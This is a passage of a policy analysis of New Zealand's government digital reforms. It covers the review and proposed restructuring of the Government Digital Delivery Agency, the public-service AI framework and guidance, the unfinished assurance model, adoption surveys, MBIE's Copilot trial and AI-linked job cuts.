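Soon after the GDDA's creation, the Public Service Commissioner, by then Sir Brian Roche, ordered a rapid review of what it should do and whether it could do it. The reviewers were Adrian Littlewood, a former chief executive of Auckland Airport, Justin Gray, a former managing director of Datacom, and Matt Crockett, who had led large organisational overhauls. They had three weeks, in which they read official documents and interviewed agency leaders, GDDA staff, technology suppliers, former executives, and digital agencies in Australia and Britain. Roche released their slides, known as the Digital Reset Plan, on 2 July 2026.

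*Delivering Digital Government*, a set of slides by Littlewood, Gray and Crockett, concluded that the GDDA had "only paper mandates" and very little control over funding, design or procurement. The GDDA cost $42 million a year, had the equivalent of 170 full-time staff and earned about $20 million in revenue, mostly by charging other parts of government. Yet the reviewers struggled to find basic measures of how well agencies' technology spending was working. One agency leader said that the GDDA's advisers had "just helped us to admire the problem". Suppliers reported that large agencies often bypassed the GDDA, which had responded by asking the suppliers to name those agencies.

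On AI, the reviewers found "activity rather than an AI strategy". Agencies had reported 272 uses, but only 20% were in operation and many duplicated one another. One large agency had to rely on AI tools in Australian data centres because its supplier said a single agency's demand did not justify the investment in New Zealand. Several agencies buying together might have justified it, which is a good argument for central leadership.

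The finding of weak influence is the most convincing because it does not depend on the interviews alone. The Commission had already described the GCDO as lacking regulatory powers, and the slides quote a 2025 Cabinet paper that blamed earlier failures partly on "inadequate operationalisation of GCDO mandates". The criticisms of the GDDA's competence are harder to assess. The reviewers disguised their examples, quoted people anonymously and did not report how many they had interviewed. Agency leaders may prefer a weak centre, and suppliers who asked for closer partnerships stood to gain contracts. The reviewers list neither MBIE nor the Privacy Commissioner as interviewees, though both were obvious sources on AI policy. They also used the name GDDA for the office's years in Internal Affairs, so much of their evidence concerns the arrangement that Cabinet had just replaced.

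The reviewers' main advice was to make the GDDA smaller and more expert. It would keep strategy, standards, assurance and large-scale procurement, and other agencies would take over running services. A draft list of its duties includes being the "AI lead", responsible for strategy and ethics across government. The reviewers wanted projects to need the agreement of both the GDDA and the Treasury before receiving funding, which would give the role some force. They took the idea from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which has no statutory powers either but takes part in federal spending approvals.

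The advice to stop running services also drew on Australian experience. The reviewers reported the view that combining strategy with delivery would "guarantee failure". But they noted that Britain and Singapore keep a dedicated delivery function within the same overall structure, so the case for separating the two is less settled than that warning suggests.

### The proposal to cut the GDDA

Roche said in July that he would consider the findings before making decisions, according to the Public Service Commission (2026). On 11 November, four days after the election, the Commission presented staff with a proposed restructuring that largely follows the reviewers' advice. News Wire's *Public Service Commission plans to cut nearly a third of New Zealand* (2026) reports the details, which came from the Public Service Association (PSA), the union for public servants.

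The GDDA's permanent roles would fall from 158 to 113, a cut of 28%, and its fixed-term roles from 14 to one. Because 24 of the permanent roles were vacant, there would be 113 positions for about 134 permanent staff. The unit that delivers digital services would close. The unit responsible for Māori digital matters and relations with the Crown would also close, and its work would move to other parts of the Commission. The Commission's corporate services team would gain a net 18 roles.

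The PSA's national secretary, Duane Leo, called it "highly inappropriate" to start such a change under a caretaker government, especially for the organisation that advises others on how to behave during that period. News Wire pointed out that a department's chief executive normally decides how to restructure staff, which might be the Commission's defence. Leo also argued that the public service would lose expertise just as it was trying to use more technology. The reviewers would answer that the GDDA had too many people for its core work and needed different skills, but cutting staff does not by itself bring in better experts or give them a say over funding.

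His more practical objection was that the proposal did not make clear who would support the websites the delivery unit looks after, including govt.nz, the main public entry point to government information. The reviewers had advised finding a suitable host agency for each shared service. The Commission had not published a reply by 14 November. Consultation with staff was due to close on 2 December, and the new structure is not expected to be in place until mid-April 2027.

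## Encouraging agencies to use AI while managing the risks

In June 2024 Cabinet agreed to encourage agencies to adopt AI "for its benefits, while managing the risks". Officials have since produced a framework, guidance, training courses and a two-year work programme, mostly to increase the use of AI. The main new safeguard that Collins described to ministers, a model for checking AI systems, was still missing from the GCDO's published material in June 2026.

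### What Collins told ministers to expect

In the paper MBIE released, Collins outlined a programme in which the GCDO would help agencies try out AI and use it more widely, build staff skills, and use the government's combined buying power to negotiate better terms with suppliers. Refreshed guidance and a new "Assurance Model" would strengthen risk management. Assurance means checking that a system works as intended and that the agency has its risks under control.

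Collins also wanted the "right-sizing" of risk management, which suggests light checks on minor uses and closer checks on dangerous ones. She warned that public acceptance was "hard to build but easy to lose". Most agencies in the GCDO's late-2023 survey were only starting to use AI, and they wanted help with privacy, security and bias, and with hiring scarce specialists.

### The Framework and the guidance

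Paul James, then the GCDO, launched the *Public Service AI Framework* on 30 January 2025 and described his programme as "uptake-focused support" (Department of Internal Affairs, 2025). The framework covers every kind of AI. It sets out a vision of responsible adoption, five principles drawn from the OECD's values, and six "pillars" for the work programme: governance, guardrails, capability, innovation, social licence and a "global voice".

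The Framework is explicitly "not binding" on agencies. RNZ's *Government releases artificial intelligence framework for use by public service* (2025) reported that agencies must disclose how AI affects outcomes, and that public servants have a right to be consulted when AI changes their work. Neither the requirement nor the right is enforceable through the Framework alone. The GCDO wrongly attributes the "acute risks" test for new regulation to Cabinet, when it came from Collins.

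ITP's *Govt's plan on a page for public sector AI* complained of "a dearth of supporting information" behind what was then a single slide. Bocacao, Knott and Lensen (2026) of Victoria University of Wellington later argued more specifically, in *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI*, that agencies faced overlapping advice from different officials. One chapter, *The GCDO's PSAIF and RAIG are not currently a unified guidance framework*, accepts the Framework as a strategy but finds that it does not tell agencies how to carry it out. The Framework lists the Official Information Act, for example, without explaining how far the Act limits the use of systems that cannot give reasons for their decisions.

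The GCDO issued more practical advice in February 2025 in its *Responsible AI Guidance for the Public Service* (2025), which covers generative AI. It replaced the interim guidance of July 2023, which had advised agencies to keep generative AI away from sensitive data and critical operations, and to avoid giving it personal data where possible. The Public Service Commission had told Willis that the rewrite was meant to reduce risk aversion. Collins emphasised shorter waits and lower costs in *Guidance For Safe Use Of AI In The Public Sector* when the new version came out.

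The guidance still asks a lot of an agency that wants to use a generative AI tool. The agency should:

- put a senior official in charge of adopting AI safely
- assess the risks, and the effects on privacy if the tool uses personal information
- keep accountable people involved in using the tool and its outputs
- certify the tool under the government's information security manual before staff get access
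- publish information about its use of AI and keep a register

These are mostly recommendations, and agencies remain responsible for their own use. The security step has more force because, according to Bocacao and colleagues, the Government Chief Information Security Officer mandates the manual. Agencies must also comply with privacy, human rights and official information laws, and with the Public Records Act 2005, which requires staff to record how AI affected their agency's work. Agencies bidding for new money are expected to follow the guidance.

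### Training

Collins announced two training programmes in May 2025, in *AI Training To Boost Public Sector Productivity*. Senior leaders could take three masterclasses on AI and the decisions it involves. Other staff could take a five-week online course to learn the basics and present their own ideas for using AI. The course would start with about 50 people from ten agencies and run again during the year, but this first intake was very small for a core public service of more than 60,000.

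Staff were already using AI with little training or guidance. Earlier that year the NZ Herald reported on a survey of 900 members of the PSA, the public servants' union. Of those using AI, 94% had started on their own initiative and only 12% had received training. Of those trained, 30% had learned about AI and privacy. More than half of all respondents said nobody had told them what information they must not put into public tools such as ChatGPT. Union members who answer a survey about AI may not be typical, but their answers suggest that many agencies had not passed on even the simplest part of the GCDO's advice.

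### The work programme to 2027

The Government Chief Digital Officer then set out a work programme of 15 initiatives in four focus areas.

| Focus area | Initiatives | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Common use tools | AI hub, accelerator lab, sandbox, annual survey | Share tools, develop low-risk uses that many agencies can copy, offer safe places for trials and track adoption |
| Safe and responsible AI | Assurance model and toolkit, safety and security certification | Check systems in practice and certify them in a standard way |
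| Customer and partnerships | AI marketplace, Govt.nz assistant, supplier agreements, international collaboration, public service event | Make AI easier to buy, help people find government information and exchange experience |
| AI workforce | Executive training, practitioner training, marketplace for trainers, community of practice | Build skills and spread good practice |

The GCDO's one-page version, *Artificial Intelligence in the New Zealand Public Service Work Programme to 2027*, adds a line for leading the programme, including communications and advice to ministers.

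Only two of the work programme's 15 initiatives are mainly about safety. Others have a safety element, such as the sandbox, which would let agencies test AI away from real services, and the hub, which would hold registers of AI systems. But the programme's stated aim is to accelerate uptake, with safe use as a means to that end. Governance, guardrails and social licence (public trust in how agencies use AI) were three of the Framework's six pillars. The work programme combines governance and guardrails into one focus area and has no separate area for social licence.

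Most of what officials had visibly delivered by late 2026 also encouraged uptake. They had run the annual survey, training and a community of practice, and held a public service AI event in 2025. The GCDO had piloted the Govt.nz assistant, which answers questions about government services, and planned to add it to the government app. Agencies also had an AI policy template and advice on keeping records, which are useful, but neither is a way to check whether a system works. Both are part of the GCDO's *Public Service AI Toolkit*, and the GCDO's *About the AI Toolkit* describes these resources as "not mandatory".

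### The assurance model

Internal Affairs did commission advice on how such checks might work. Jackson, Dobbie and colleagues, in *Scoping an AI assurance regime*, reviewed existing New Zealand rules and the approaches of six other governments. They proposed asking five things about each use of AI:

1. Do the benefits outweigh the costs?
2. Can the system do the task at least as well as people?
3. Does the use meet the law and social expectations?
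4. Is it safe and secure?
5. Does the agency have the right controls in place?

The amount of checking would depend on the risk. Training and guidance might be enough for a low-risk use, while a riskier one could need a trial in which people and the AI did the same work. For instance, a welfare agency could have its staff and an AI system assess the same benefit applications, then compare the results before relying on the system. Jackson and colleagues also suggested a public register of every government use of AI, including how well each one performed.

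Jackson and colleagues thought existing rules probably would not be enough. New Zealand already had rules on human oversight, privacy and ethics, but these were spread across a "complex mosaic" of documents, and agencies were unlikely to consider all of them. They argued that a single system of assurance could also speed adoption, since chief executives could approve projects with more confidence.

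The Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO) was still developing the assurance model when the February 2025 guidance came out, and told agencies to do their own risk assessments in the meantime. The model was still unfinished in March 2026, according to *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, another chapter of the Victoria University paper. In June 2026, two years after Collins described the model to Cabinet, the GCDO listed a framework, guidance, a toolkit and surveys among its AI material, but no assurance model.

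Under the Algorithm Charter, agencies promise to use algorithms in ways that maintain public trust, and a toolkit helps them assess the effects of a planned system. These assessments are voluntary, and Bocacao and colleagues found that no agency had published a completed one. Some agencies may have done assessments privately, but outsiders cannot tell how many or how well.

### Māori data

An assurance model would also have to deal with Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should control data about their people, culture and resources. Collins's 2024 paper treated the subject mainly as a question of access. After meeting the Data Iwi Leaders' Group, which represents iwi (tribes) on data issues, she wrote that the danger for Māori was being left out of the improvements AI could bring to services.

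Jackson and colleagues wanted officials to balance those benefits against control over data. They cited principles by Karaitiana Taiuru under which agencies should involve Māori early and obtain free, prior and informed consent before using Māori data to develop AI. The 2025 guidance has a section on Māori and generative AI, and makes involving iwi part of the responsible official's job. The work programme places Māori views under safe and responsible AI, but none of its 15 initiatives is specifically about them. Te Kāhui Raraunga, a Māori data organisation, has developed its own model for governing AI and called for an urgent overhaul of the Algorithm Charter.

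### What the surveys count

The GCDO has surveyed agencies since 2023, but has not asked the same question each time.

| Survey | Sample | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | More than 50 organisations | Current and planned use, benefits and risks | 35% of respondents reported no use and 48% "emerging" use |
| 2024 | 37 organisations | Ideas for using AI | 108 use cases, 15 of them operational |
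| 2025 | 70 organisations | Current and planned use cases | 272 use cases, 55 operational |
| 2026 | 59 organisations | Current and planned use cases | 545 use cases, 167 operational |

The GCDO sent its first survey to 99 organisations, according to its *cross-agency survey for artificial intelligence (AI)*. The 2025 results, in its *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)*, came from a wider range of organisations, which accounts for part of that year's increase in use cases. The total rose two and a half times, while the average per organisation rose by about a third.

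The growth in 2026 is more convincing because the number of organisations reporting barely changed. In the Government Digital Delivery Agency's *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)*, 42 core public service organisations reported 432 use cases, up from 207 reported by 44 organisations in 2025. Agencies were therefore either planning and using much more AI or getting better at reporting it.

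Neither total measures benefit or harm, because each case counts once regardless of how many people use it or how well it works. A meeting summariser used by thousands of people counts the same as a small experiment. Most of the 545 cases were not yet operational. Agencies reported savings in time and money, but the published results give no dollar value for them and do not count errors, complaints or abandoned projects.

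The public also had to wait for the survey's raw data. The 2025 results were public by 13 August that year, when RNZ published *AI use in public service doubled since last year* (2025). When a member of the public later asked for the raw data, Internal Affairs replied that it would release it in May 2026 (Marcus, 2026, *2025 cross-agency AI usage survey raw data*).

The Institute of Directors' *The next phase of public sector AI* suggested that larger agencies publish registers of their AI systems instead. Each entry would name a system and its senior owner, and state its level of risk and whether it had gone through assurance. A register would not prove that a system was beneficial, but it would show which agency to question. The February 2025 guidance already recommends keeping a register.

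### MBIE drops its AI policy

MBIE is a good test of the two aims because it leads AI policy for the economy and writes guidance for businesses on responsible use. It had tried the AI assistant Microsoft Copilot with a small group of staff, according to its *Use of artificial intelligence relating to the South Island portfolio*. The PSA said the ministry then gave the union a day's notice before switching Copilot on in May 2025.

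At about the same time, MBIE's new internal AI Council told the ministry to write a policy on responsible use. A group from six units, including legal, ethics and privacy, worked on it. Consultation ran from December to late January and drew almost 90 submissions from staff and the union, according to documents obtained by RNZ reporter Pennington. Submitters raised concerns about training, how the ministry would assess and approve uses of AI, and a "lack of consideration" of Māori data sovereignty and the Treaty.

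MBIE stopped work on the policy in March 2026 without telling staff. It said it wanted to "normalise" AI and manage it through existing oversight of technology. Collins reasoned similarly about an AI Act, arguing that existing rules can cover a new tool. The argument has some merit, since another policy might have added to the overlapping advice that Bocacao and colleagues criticised. But the submissions had identified problems that people expected the policy to address, and MBIE did not tell them how its existing oversight would address those problems. The GCDO's guidance recommends that agencies develop AI policies and share them publicly.

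That same month MBIE tried using AI to draft ministers' replies to letters from the public. Seven people prompted Copilot to write drafts, which staff then checked. The assessment, a joint study with Victoria University, found significant efficiency benefits as long as people controlled the process and reviewed the results. It also found invented content, an inappropriate tone, unfilled placeholders and "portfolio overreach", which presumably means replies that strayed into another minister's responsibilities. In the GCDO's 2023 survey, only five responses named false outputs as a risk, compared with 72 for ethics and bias.

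Most staff accepted the first draft or made only minor changes. Many drafts may have been good, but the assessment warned that accepting them with so little editing increased the risk of errors getting through. It relied on a "robust human review step" to contain that risk, which seems inconsistent with how little reviewers changed. Because the trial had seven participants, it can show that these faults occur but not how often they would occur in normal use.

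The study recommended that new staff work without AI for their first six months to learn the job, then use AI on increasingly complex letters as they gain experience. It also proposed expanding AI "across all common processes" within 12 to 24 months. AI agents, which can carry out several steps with less direction, would sort letters by complexity, look up the relevant policy and write drafts for people to review. The work might later extend to briefings and draft Cabinet papers. MBIE told Pennington that these were not its own recommendations and did not say whether it had accepted them. However, it was already testing agents on ministerial letters.

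Fleur Fitzsimons, a PSA national secretary, said nobody had told the union about the trial or involved it in plans to expand AI. She also objected to any attempt to replace thousands of experienced staff and "expect a chatbot to pick up the slack". The union has an interest in protecting jobs, but the trial partly supports her, because its favourable result depended on people having the time and knowledge to check the drafts.

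### AI and a smaller public service

In 2026 ministers added a smaller workforce to their aims for AI. The 2024 paper had mentioned efficiency and value for money but set no target for jobs. In August 2025 Sir Brian Roche, the Public Service Commissioner, was already working on a plan to merge 42 core agencies into 15 to 20, using shared technology and "a lot more AI". The details come from 16 official documents described in RNZ's *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026).

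In November officials discussed cutting the core workforce to 57,400. They warned that a cut that large would put front-line services at risk, and that New Zealand had not seen one since the reforms of the early 1990s. By April 2026 the workforce stood at 64,500 and officials were working towards 60,000 by 2029. Paul Goldsmith, by then the minister for both the public service and digitising government, told them to start from 55,000. They replied that this could worsen the risks to performance and suggested taking until 2031.

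Roche supported reducing the public service to 55,000 staff by 2029 and was open to going lower. He told Goldsmith that the cut should be a minimum, so that the government captured "the full impact and value of AI", and that it would require a much more "aggressive/targeted approach to AI". He expected better services from a less fragmented system. He acknowledged that ministers and chief executives would have to tolerate more risk, and that earlier attempts to find programmes to stop had had "very limited success". In May, Willis announced that 8,700 jobs would go by 2029 and criticised the public service for its "dangerously slow" adoption of digital technology and AI.

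Ministers had said the cuts would fall on back-office staff, who outnumbered front-line staff by 4,500 in late 2025. The Public Service Commission warned that many back-office staff supported front-line services indirectly, and that losing them could slow the adoption of new technology. IT and legal jobs were among those at risk, and agencies need both kinds of expertise to introduce AI safely.

RNZ found that the documents contain little detailed modelling of the savings or of what more AI would cost. Roche's plan also relied on merging agencies and stopping programmes, so it is unclear how many of the 8,700 jobs AI was supposed to replace. In November 2024, the Public Service Commission had already told Willis that small pilots had not given agencies enough confidence in future savings to invest further. Officials thought better skills and shared investment might improve the returns, but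 surveys since then have not shown by how much.

The Prime Minister's own department (DPMC) was still at an early stage of adopting AI. On 6 May 2026, Cassidy (2026) told Luxon in *Progress on DPMC's AI Adoption* that the department was pursuing "muscular adoption" of AI on an aggressive timeline. It had put the basic version of Copilot on every desktop and was about to test the licensed version with 20 people.
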